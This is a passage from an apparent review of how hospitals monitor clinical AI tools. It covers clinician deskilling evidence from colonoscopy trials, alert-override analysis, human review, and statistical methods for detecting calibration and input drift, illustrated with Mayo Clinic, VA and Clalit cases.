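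Evidence from real care is scarcer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases. One trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's report from notes by doctors who had not. This is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of what doctors do when the AI is wrong, because a doctor who adopts a sound assessment may write the same note as one who reaches it alone.

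### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who use a tool every day practise part of their job less. Any loss of skill can stay hidden while the tool works and appear during an outage, or when a clinician moves to a hospital without it. The logs would then show worse results on days without the tool than before the hospital introduced it. But different patients, busier days or staff changes could also cause this difference.

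The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, then switched it on or off by date as part of a randomised trial. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give staff time to get used to the system.

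| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's markings become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. But the average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the growths no longer being found were mostly less dangerous ones.

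#### Objections to a causal reading

AI was used on randomly chosen days, but this could not make the months before its introduction comparable with the months after. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argues that this extra workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

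The results with AI give another reason for doubt. Examinations with AI found fewer adenomas than earlier unaided examinations (25.3% against 28.4%), but they should have found more if AI helps and only unaided skill had declined. The gap could be due to chance, less attentive doctors, or something else that lowered detection both with and without AI, such as different patients or more hurried examinations.

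Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, which can happen by chance alone when a rate starts unusually high. In a published reply to letters about the study, its lead researchers called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

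#### A Norwegian trial after AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant.

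The trial's results make a large, lasting loss of skill seem less likely. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, which is below that interval, although the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and so may have been less attentive only while they could expect its help. If so, the risk is greatest where a tool is often on but sometimes fails.

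Neither study tested alerts on hospital wards, and a hospital whose sepsis alert is always on has no days without it for comparison. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. For a sepsis alert, simulation avoids turning off a possibly useful warning for real patients.

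### Learning that makes alerts unnecessary

Doctors may also learn from repeated alerts about the same omission and start to take the missing action unprompted. An alert that fires only when the action is missing will then fire less often. If the alert fires on a patient's risk alone, doctors will override it more often because they have already done what it recommends, and the override rate alone can't distinguish this learning from alert fatigue.

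A better sign of learning is that treatment increasingly starts before the alert. But a new protocol, faster laboratory results or an order the software now fills in automatically would have the same effect. Early treatment may also be unrelated to the alert, as when Michigan doctors treated most of the Epic model's true cases without needing a prompt. To test for learning, a hospital can run the alert in silent mode for a randomly chosen group of clinicians who are used to it, and see whether they keep treating patients early.

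The Norwegian trial did something similar and found little lasting benefit. Its seven less experienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, which looks like a partly lasting gain. But their patients were older by then and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and after adjustment for such differences the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. The tool helped these doctors while it was on, but the trial found no sign that it had taught them to see more without it. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. (The section on safeguards built on language models returns to learning with AI Consult, an error checker for primary care.)

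### Separating good judgement from inattention

Ancker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. They note that overrides are often justified, but that some have led to medication errors and serious harm, including deaths. They also cite a study that linked inappropriate overrides to the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. A hospital therefore needs to know which alerts clinicians override as well as how many.

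Suppose four hospitals each examine 200 alerts. The figures are invented, but they show how little the override rate reveals.

| Hospital | Right alerts followed | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts followed | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor alerts, careful clinicians | 60 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 70% |
| B: poor alerts, tired clinicians | 18 | 42 | 42 | 98 | 70% |
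| C: good alerts, careful clinicians | 180 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| D: poor alerts, uncritical clinicians | 54 | 6 | 126 | 14 | 10% |

Hospitals A and B have the same alerts and the same override rate. Clinicians in A catch every case the tool finds, while those in B respond almost at random and dismiss 70% of the correct alerts. Hospital D has the same low override rate as C, but its clinicians follow 90% of the wrong alerts and may give many patients unnecessary treatment. D's managers would conclude that the tool was working well if they judged it by its override rate.

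A hospital can build such a table by drawing a random sample of alerts and having clinicians review them. The reviewers see each record as it stood when the alert appeared, without the original clinician's response or the later outcome. Two reviewers independently judge whether the alert called for action, and a third settles disagreements. Once the judgements are final, the hospital matches them with what the original clinician did. Reviewers should also note whether treatment had already begun, because overriding a correct alert is reasonable if there is nothing left to do.

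The results can then separate causes that the override rate combines. If clinicians override a growing share of the correct alerts that still call for action, fatigue is a likely cause. If they follow a growing share of wrong alerts, they are probably checking less. If a growing share of correct alerts concern patients already under treatment, clinicians may have learned to act sooner, or other changes in care may have made the alert redundant.

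Response times and variation between clinicians help to explain overrides. A clinician who dismisses an alert within two seconds can't have reviewed the chart in that time, though they may already know the patient well. An alert that nearly everyone overrides is probably at fault, but if some clinicians override alerts that their colleagues follow for similar patients, attention, training or role may matter more. In the New York study, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, although both groups rarely accepted them.

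*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment that used a similar sorting. Physicians ranked AI outputs by how willing they were to rely on them, and the researchers compared the rankings with the correct answers. For the main system, the rate of over-reliance on wrong outputs was 23.9% (49 cases), and the rate of rejection of correct ones was 4.6% (5 cases). This suggests that physicians were more likely to trust the system too much than too little. However, the researchers counted only a top ranking as trust, so a physician who found two outputs equally reliable would still have been counted as distrusting one of them.

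A blinded review also has limits. In hospital B, the finding that clinicians overrode 70% of correct alerts is based on only 60 alerts, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a small change from one year to the next. If two reviewers each judge all 200 alerts and each judgement takes ten minutes, the review takes about 67 hours of their combined time. The sample also contains only alerts, so a hospital needs a separate sample of patients without alerts to find those whom clinicians missed because the tool didn't flag them.

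### Human review as a safeguard

Many hospitals rely on a clinician to check an AI tool's output before it affects a patient, an arrangement often called a human in the loop. The legal and ethical case for it is strong. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and disregard their output. A clinician can examine the patient, notice what the record leaves out, and answer to the patient for the decision. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that meaningful human control requires teams to recognise when automation misleads them and to act on it, which they can do only if they keep their own skills.

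Some health-system leaders doubt that people can monitor AI reliably. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said at a conference in April 2026 that humans are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms. He added that there are too few people to do this work and that relying on them as the main protection is not sustainable. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that a human check is neither feasible nor necessary in every case, because physicians increasingly trust AI and won't verify every summary and citation. He considers people essential when someone must act, for example by giving fluids to a patient whom an AI tool has identified as deteriorating.

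These are opinions from a panel discussion, but the experiments support part of them. Physicians trained in AI still reasoned worse after seeing wrong advice, even though they had only a handful of cases and no other patients waiting. Being responsible for a decision doesn't necessarily make clinicians more critical of the AI's advice. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that doctors could find it less risky to agree with an AI system than to overrule it, because they might later have to defend overruling it.

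The experiments don't show that human review is useless. In the pathology study, people did better overall with AI, and in the trial of accuracy cues, physicians did better when they could see how reliable each answer was. A hospital can use the two-by-two table to measure whether review protects patients from a particular tool's errors. In hospital A, clinicians reject every wrong alert, so review works. In hospitals B and D, they follow wrong alerts exactly as often as right ones, so review doesn't separate the tool's errors from its correct alerts, and these hospitals need another protection.

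## Detecting drift from recorded outcomes

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a safeguard's predictions with what later happened to the patients, and to repeat the comparison every week or month. This works if the hospital reliably learns which patients had the predicted event. When outcomes are recorded late, are missing or are changed by treatment, hospitals need other methods.

### What to track

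A hospital needs several measures, because a safeguard can get worse on one while holding steady on another.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The ranking of patients with and without the event | Risks that are too high or too low for everyone |
| PPV | True alerts with all alerts | Cases that triggered no alert |
| Sensitivity | True alerts with all cases | A rise in false alerts |
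| Observed-to-expected ratio | The number of events with the number predicted | Overestimates for some patients that cancel out underestimates for others |
| Calibration intercept | The general level of predicted and real risks | The same cancelling errors |
| Calibration slope | The spread of predicted and real risks | Risks that are too high or too low for everyone |

The expected number of events is the sum of the patients' predicted risks. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 8%, the expected number is 80. If 60 have the event, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.75, and the model overestimates risk on average.

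A change in the event rate can leave both the AUROC and the calibration slope intact. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the slope of a model that was never updated stayed within 0.02 of the ideal value. Only its calibration intercept showed the problem, moving further from zero at every check.

The intercept and slope come from an equation that relates predicted risks to real ones:

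logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The logit of a risk is the natural logarithm of its odds. An analyst uses logistic regression to estimate the intercept, a, and the slope, b, from each patient's predicted risk and whether that patient had the event. If the predictions are right at every level of risk, a is 0 and b is 1.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a below 0, b = 1 | Predicted risks are too high for everyone | With a = −0.72, a predicted 20% is really 11% |
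| a above 0, b = 1 | Predicted risks are too low for everyone | With a = 0.36, a predicted 20% is really 26% |
| a = 0, b below 1 | Predictions are too extreme | With b = 0.7, a predicted 90% is really 82%, and a predicted 2% is really 6% |
| a = 0, b above 1 | Predictions are too close to the middle | With b = 1.3, a predicted 90% is really 95%, and a predicted 10% is really 5% |

If the event rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, as in the earlier example, a previously well-calibrated model would have an intercept of −0.72. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* tested a kidney injury model on outside data and found an intercept of 0.36, meaning that patients' actual odds of injury were about 1.4 times the predicted odds. The slope was nearly right, at 1.04, and recalibration reduced the intercept to 0.06. Kopanitsa found slopes close to 0.7 in the deterioration and sepsis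 systems after their first six months.

When a model's predictions are too extreme, the low ones are dangerous because they understate risk. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 0% for a group of patients, 25% of whom have the event. These patients would never reach an alert threshold.

When b differs from 1, the intercept is harder to interpret because it gives the correction only for patients with a predicted risk of 50%, whose logit is zero. Few patients on a ward have a risk that high. Analysts therefore often estimate the intercept with b fixed at 1. This version, called calibration-in-the-large, shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall.

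### Control charts

Any weekly measure moves up and down by chance. A control chart shows which movements are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. For PPV, a hospital would build one as follows:

1. Choose a baseline period in which the safeguard worked acceptably. Suppose that clinicians review 100 alerts a week and that the baseline PPV is 30%.
2. Calculate the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a week's result. Here it is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points.
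3. Set a lower limit three standard errors below the baseline, at about 16%. Statisticians call this a three-sigma limit.
4. Plot the PPV each week and investigate any result below the limit.

A result below the limit is called a flag, to distinguish the monitoring team's warnings from the alerts that clinicians receive. The table shows how likely a flag is in a given week under this limit and under a stricter two-sigma limit of 20.8%.

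| True PPV | NNE | Weeks flagged, three-sigma limit | Weeks flagged, two-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 3.3 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2% | 15% |
| 17% | 5.9 | 46% | 82% |

A fall to 17% nearly doubles the NNE. The three-sigma chart would have a little under a 50% chance of flagging it in any given week, because 17% is still just above the limit. The chance of at least one flag in four weeks is about 91%, so the hospital would probably find out within a month. The chart would take 47 weeks on average to flag a fall to 25%.

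A baseline estimated from four weeks of reviewed alerts has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the limit could easily be a few points too high or too low.

### CUSUM charts

A control chart judges each week separately, so it ignores a run of results that are all slightly low. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trace the method to a 1954 paper by Page and give its usual formula, which for a fall in PPV becomes:

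new sum = max(0, old sum + baseline PPV − this week's PPV − K)

K is an allowance for chance, equal to half the smallest fall the hospital wants to detect quickly. It stops small shortfalls from accumulating and lets good weeks bring the sum back towards zero. The chart raises a flag when the sum exceeds a limit, H.

A hospital that wants to catch a fall from 30% to 20% would set K at 5 points. With H at 12 points, six disappointing weeks might look like this:

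| Week | PPV | Change before the floor at zero | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 24% | +1 | 4 |
| 4 | 21% | +4 | 8 |
| 5 | 23% | +2 | 10 |
| 6 | 21% | +4 | 14: flag |

None of these results is below even the two-sigma limit, but together they are strong evidence of a decline.

Analysts choose H by calculating the average run length, which is the average time until a flag appears when nothing has changed. A higher H makes false flags rarer and detection slower. In this example, false flags would be at least as rare as on the three-sigma control chart. A standard approximation suggests that a fall to 25% would produce a flag after about four months on average, compared with nearly eleven on the control chart.

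Franck and colleagues extend the method to calibration. The analyst first specifies the miscalibration to look for, such as real odds that are twice the predicted odds. For each patient, the chart divides the probability of the actual outcome under that assumption by its probability under the original prediction, then adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running sum. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, doubled odds would mean a risk of 18.2%. If the patient has the event, the sum rises by ln(0.182/0.10), or 0.60. If not, it falls by 0.10. An event in a patient with a predicted risk of 50% adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising.

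This version needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial model whose workings the vendor keeps secret. Its limits also adjust to the mix of patients to keep the false-alarm rate constant. But Franck and colleagues demonstrated it on a neural network that distinguishes pictures of vehicles from those of animals, so its performance on hospital data is still unknown.

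### The Davis calibration drift detector

Once a hospital knows that calibration has drifted, it needs to decide which recent patients to use for a correction. Older records may describe conditions that no longer apply, but too few records give an unreliable result. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, designed a detector that flags the drift and selects the records. It works in four steps:

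1. The program keeps a calibration curve, similar to the equation above, and adjusts it slightly after each patient's outcome arrives. If the curve puts a patient's risk at 10% and the event occurs, the program raises the intercept by a small fraction of the 90-point error. If the event doesn't occur, the intercept falls by the same fraction of 10 points. The slope moves in a similar way. This procedure is online stochastic gradient descent, and a further algorithm, Adam, controls the size of the steps.
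2. The program compares the model's prediction for each patient with the current curve. If the model predicts 20% and the curve indicates 11%, the calibration error is 9 points.
3. An algorithm called adaptive windowing (Adwin) stores the recent errors. It repeatedly divides them into an older and a newer group and compares the averages. While the averages are similar, the window grows. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, the program issues a flag and discards the older group. It ignores improvements.
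4. The patients who remain in the window supply the data for an update.

The adaptive window avoids the difficult choice of a fixed window size. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a fixed window to monitor models for COVID-19 inpatients in New York. The team checked calibration in the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated the models when miscalibration passed a threshold. The models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic. However, after a sudden change, a window of that size would at first contain mostly patients from before the change, while a much smaller window would give noisier estimates.

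#### Performance in simulations and hospital data

In both simulations and case studies, Davis and colleagues found that the detector identified calibration drift accurately. In the simulations, the windows it selected contained mostly patients from after the drift began. Only a simulation can test this precisely, because hospital records don't show exactly when drift began.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, applied the detector to 1.7 million operations at VA hospitals. Using operations from 2013, they trained three random forest models to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. They then followed two copies of each model from 2014 to 2023, leaving one unchanged and updating the other whenever the detector detected worsening calibration and a statistical test supported a change.

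| Predicted event | Updates | Result of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2014, 2018 | Stable calibration, but accuracy not restored |
| Pneumonia | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | Stable calibration, but accuracy not restored |
| Readmission | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | Calibration and accuracy at least about as good as at the start, but lower sensitivity |

Accuracy here means the share of patients a model classified correctly at its cut-off. Accuracy did not always recover, which is unsurprising because the detector monitors only calibration.

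The readmission model shows why a hospital should track sensitivity as well. The unchanged copy caught a growing share of readmissions, while updating reduced sensitivity to below its initial level. The likely reason is that readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, so the unchanged model overestimated risk and placed more patients above the 8.8% cut-off, both those who would be readmitted and those who would not. Correcting the risk estimates removed many false positives but also some true positives.

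All three models needed an update in their first year. Some of the miscalibration may have been present from the start, since the observed-to-expected ratio on the 2013 test data was already 0.92 for both death and pneumonia. The study compared the detector only with leaving the models unchanged, so it can't show whether the detector does better than a simple annual update.

The detector fits a logistic curve to a model's predictions, whatever kind of model produced them, and the VA study used it successfully with random forests. Franck and colleagues describe the method as limited to logistic regression models, which seems to be a misreading.

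### How monitoring creates its own alert fatigue

Hospitals usually monitor more than one chart. Tracking five measures for each of ten safeguards, for example, takes 50 charts. If the charts are independent and use a lower two-sigma limit, each has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given week. The monitoring team should therefore expect about one false alarm every week, even when no safeguard has gotten worse.

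The team then faces the same problem as a nurse with a poor sepsis alert. In most weeks no safeguard has drifted, so every flag is false, and a team that spends months investigating such flags is likely to start dismissing them. If the PPV of one of the 50 safeguards has just fallen from 30% to 17%, the two-sigma chart would probably flag it, but about one false flag would arrive in the same week, so only about half of the flags would be worth investigating. Three-sigma limits would reduce false alarms to about one every four months, but the chart would probably miss the fall in its first week.

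The team can reduce false alarms by investigating only when a chart is below its two-sigma limit for two weeks in a row. With this rule, 50 charts would produce a false alarm about once a year, and a fall to 17% would still lead to an investigation after the first two weeks about two-thirds of the time. But one very bad week would not be enough to start an investigation, so a hospital might also keep a three-sigma limit to catch sudden failures.

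Charts for the same safeguard are correlated. PPV and the observed-to-expected ratio, for example, tend to fall together when events become rarer. The correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster, and a cluster can look like convincing evidence of a real problem.

A false alarm can also make a safeguard worse if the hospital responds by changing the model. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models*, one set of simulations kept the event rate constant, so there was nothing to correct. The updated models had intercepts and slopes further from their ideal values than those of the unchanged model.

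### Monitoring subgroups of patients

An overall average can stay stable while a safeguard gets worse for women, for one ethnic group or for patients on one ward. Charting each group separately can reveal this, but it requires more charts, with fewer patients in each.

If 10 of the 100 alerts each week concern patients from a minority group, the standard error for that group is 14.5 points. The lower three-sigma limit would then be below zero, so the chart could not flag a fall in PPV even if every alert for the group were false. Combining 13 weeks of results reduces the standard error to 4.0 points, which is about as precise as the weekly figure for all patients, but a problem could then last for three months before the hospital has enough data to detect it.

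Even national data can include too few patients or deaths to compare a model's performance reliably between groups. In the VA study, women accounted for about 159,000 operations and men for 1.58 million. The test data from 2013 probably included fewer than 30 deaths among women. The mortality model's sensitivity was an estimated 9 points higher for women than for men, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23 points lower to 22 points higher. The researchers compared only Black and White patients by race because the other groups were too small.

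Monitoring only the gap between two groups can mislead, because the gap may close when performance worsens for the better-served group. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed without any benefit to women. Updating the model helped men more than women, which kept the original gap open. The model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and updating improved it for both groups without closing the resulting gap. Davis and colleagues conclude that maintaining a model for the whole population can leave such gaps in place or widen them. A hospital should therefore track performance for each group as well as the difference between groups.

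### Changes that matter clinically

A control limit shows whether chance could plausibly explain a change, but not whether the change matters to patients or staff. That depends partly on how many patients the hospital has.

With 10,000 reviewed alerts in each period instead of 100, the three-sigma limit would be 28.6%. A fall in PPV from 30% to 28% would then usually trigger a flag, although it would raise the NNE only from 3.3 to 3.6, which clinicians would hardly notice. A fall to 25% would add more work than a fall to 28%, but with 100 alerts a week it would usually go undetected for months.

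*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a different rule, in which a hospital flags a model when a measure falls more than a preset margin below its original test value. The margin can reflect what matters clinically, but the rule doesn't account for chance. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the safeguard produces 100 alerts a week, a safeguard whose true PPV was still its original 30% would be flagged in more than one week in ten.

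Hospitals can combine the two approaches. Clinicians first decide what would justify action, such as an NNE above 5 or a sensitivity below 70%. The analyst then calculates how many patients are needed to detect that change reliably and makes each monitoring period long enough to include them. Sensitivity usually needs the longest period, because its standard error depends on the number of cases. If a hospital has 20 cases of sepsis a month and its safeguard catches 80% of them, the standard error for one month is 9 percentage points. For a rare event, the hospital may therefore check sensitivity only every few months, even if someone checks the number of alerts every day.

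A written plan also makes it harder to explain away poor results. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Ravi Parikh, who studied drift in the VA's CAN algorithm, recommends that health systems define their recalibration plans in advance.

### Control Tower at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic's experience shows what such monitoring involves and how easily it can omit outcomes. Since 2018, two of its hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, have run a model called Control Tower on all inpatients to identify those who may need palliative care. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* describes how a staff member reviews the predictions and records an assessment.

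*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring. The team intended to record whether patients received palliative care so that it could test the model's predictions. But this required a separate data pipeline, and the team set the plan aside as other work accumulated. Instead, it monitored the predicted probabilities and the model's 126 inputs.

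Four data scientists took turns monitoring the model, a month at a time. The one on duty checked the monitoring platform every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The platform compared the latest two weeks of predictions and inputs with the training data. It listed each input's importance to the model so that the data scientist could prioritize changes likely to affect predictions. It also showed missing values and the number of predictions each day, since a day without predictions would indicate a technical failure.

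Most of the problems were technical, such as an unavailable database or an expired security certificate. In the most instructive case, the team noticed a gradual decline in tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and traced it to a new laboratory code that the model's software did not recognise. Linking the new code to the old input solved the problem. Retraining the model instead might have taught it that troponin tests had become rare.

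The platform also coloured an input's chart red when its values had drifted significantly from the training data, using a P value of 0.05. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. The team did not treat every significant shift as an error. They discussed shifts by email before deciding whether to act, because members could disagree about whether a 5% shift in an input mattered. They considered fixed cut-offs for each input impractical because there were so many inputs and their importance varied.

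The team summarised all of this for clinical staff in four colours. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change to the display. Yellow meant there were possible problems, such as day-old scores, and staff could use the tool at their discretion. Red meant there was a serious fault, such as a missing input, and staff were to stop using the tool until the team had fixed it.

Faust and colleagues judge that the model's predictions stayed mostly consistent. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they call statistically significant but "functionally small". But if that figure is in percentage points, the rise comes to about 3.7 points over two years, which could be substantial for a model whose predictions cluster near zero. Patients may have become more likely to need palliative care, or the model may have begun to overestimate their need. The team had no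 recorded outcomes, so they could not tell which.

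## Detecting drift when outcomes are late, missing or altered by treatment

Even a hospital that can collect the outcome data Mayo Clinic's team lacked may have to wait for it. If a model predicts hospital admission over the next year, nobody can fully check its first predictions until that year is over. Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records, for example when a patient the model rated as safe later falls ill and goes to a different hospital. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) write in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* that most hospitals that buy commercial tools can't measure performance or drift independently and must rely on the vendor.

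If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the outcome is known on time, but the correct alert looks like a false alarm.

### Monitoring inputs and scores

Without outcomes, a hospital can still compare the data entering a model, and the scores it produces, with those from a period when it worked well. The population stability index (PSI) expresses the difference as a single number. An analyst divides the values into bands, applies this formula to each band and adds up the results:

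(share now − share at baseline) × ln(share now / share at baseline)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed. This invented example is for a model that issues an alert when the predicted risk is above 20%:

| Predicted risk | Share of patients at baseline | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 5–10% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 10–20% | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
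| Above 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The total is 0.07. By a common rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so this month would pass even though the share of patients who trigger an alert has doubled. A hospital should therefore count its alerts as well as calculate the index.

The PSI also does not account for chance, whereas a two-sample test does. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two curves, one for each period, that show the share of patients at or below each value. Suppose that gap is 10 percentage points. With 200 patients in each period, chance could plausibly explain it, because the limit at the usual 5% level is 13.6 points. With 1,000 in each period, the limit is 6.1 points, so the test flags the change. With 10,000, the limit is 1.9 points, and the test will flag many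 shifts that make no difference to care.

Testing one input at a time can miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, the share of patients with a fever and the share with a fast pulse may stay the same while fewer patients have both. A test called maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records. The analyst chooses a formula for how similar two records are, then checks whether recent records resemble each other more than they resemble older ones. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend this test for data with many inputs, but warn that with more inputs, a hospital generally needs more patients to detect the same change.

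### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Rodman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which input monitoring worked. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay within a year. Nurses follow up with these patients every six months to two years, depending on predicted risk. Clalit trained the model on data from January 2018 to January 2019 and monitored its inputs after launch.

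In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. The model uses each patient's latest LDH value, so the inputs shifted gradually as patients had new tests. The monitoring system detected the shift in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. Complete outcomes for patients scored in March 2023 would not have been available until March 2024.

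Noori and colleagues then simulated the effect by running the model on past records, with and without a correction for the new LDH values. After 18 months, the new kit would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. For the rest, the change would have been at most 0.1 points, which is unlikely to affect how often a nurse calls. They present these results as evidence that small input shifts could lead to clinically meaningful errors, but they do not report whether the predictions became less accurate or how many patients' follow-up would have changed.

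An input alarm therefore does not necessarily mean harm. The changed input may have little weight in the model, as LDH apparently did here. The change may also be real, such as a hospital admitting sicker patients, and the model may be handling it correctly.

Concept drift, by contrast, can cause harm without triggering an input alarm. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with the same signs. The hospital admits the same kinds of patients and the model gives them the same scores, so charts of inputs and scores stay level. But only 150 of every 1,000 alerts are now true cases, down from 300.

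Outdated measurements can also go unnoticed. Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of BEACON, an intensive care model that predicts circulatory failure partly from lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their latest lactate result got older. A clinician could mistake this fall for recovery. A chart of lactate values might not reveal the problem, because an old result keeps its value, but a chart of the results' ages would. An earlier evaluation of the model had found only a minor effect because it excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing.

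### Dolin and colleagues' testing proposal

Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of statistical tests. A hospital first tests whether its data have changed since launch. If they have, it tests whether the model performs worse. If it does, the hospital identifies the affected patients, collects their outcomes and recalibrates the model. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-launch monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

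| Test | What it compares between two periods | Needs outcomes? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs | No | The same signs still carry the same risk |
| Label shift | Outcomes | Yes | Patients with and without the event look as they did before |
| Concept drift | Inputs and outcomes together | Yes | The mix of inputs has not changed |
| Performance loss | A measure such as PPV | Yes | The hospital has chosen an acceptable loss |
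| Local errors | Inputs together with whether each prediction was correct | Yes | Enough patients with known outcomes in each group |

The test for local errors is meant to detect failures that an average can hide. For example, Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. For evening visits, it predicted that 31.7% of patients would not attend, but the actual figure was 58.5%. These visits made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error hardly affected the overall results.

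The performance test detects only losses larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the two hypotheses are:

H₀: old performance − new performance ≤ 5 points

H₁: old performance − new performance > 5 points

Suppose clinicians review 400 alerts from each period and the original PPV is 30%. At the usual 5% level, the test would reject H₀ only if the new PPV were about 20% or lower. Dolin and colleagues suggest this test as a way to demonstrate sustained performance, but failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there is none. A hospital that wants evidence of sustained performance would do better to swap the hypotheses and test whether the loss is smaller than 5 points. With 400 alerts per period, the tool would then pass only if its PPV had not fallen at all.

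All of these tests assume that the patients within each period are independent. Repeated scores of the same patient break this assumption. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions a day, and treating them as 96 patients would greatly overstate the evidence.

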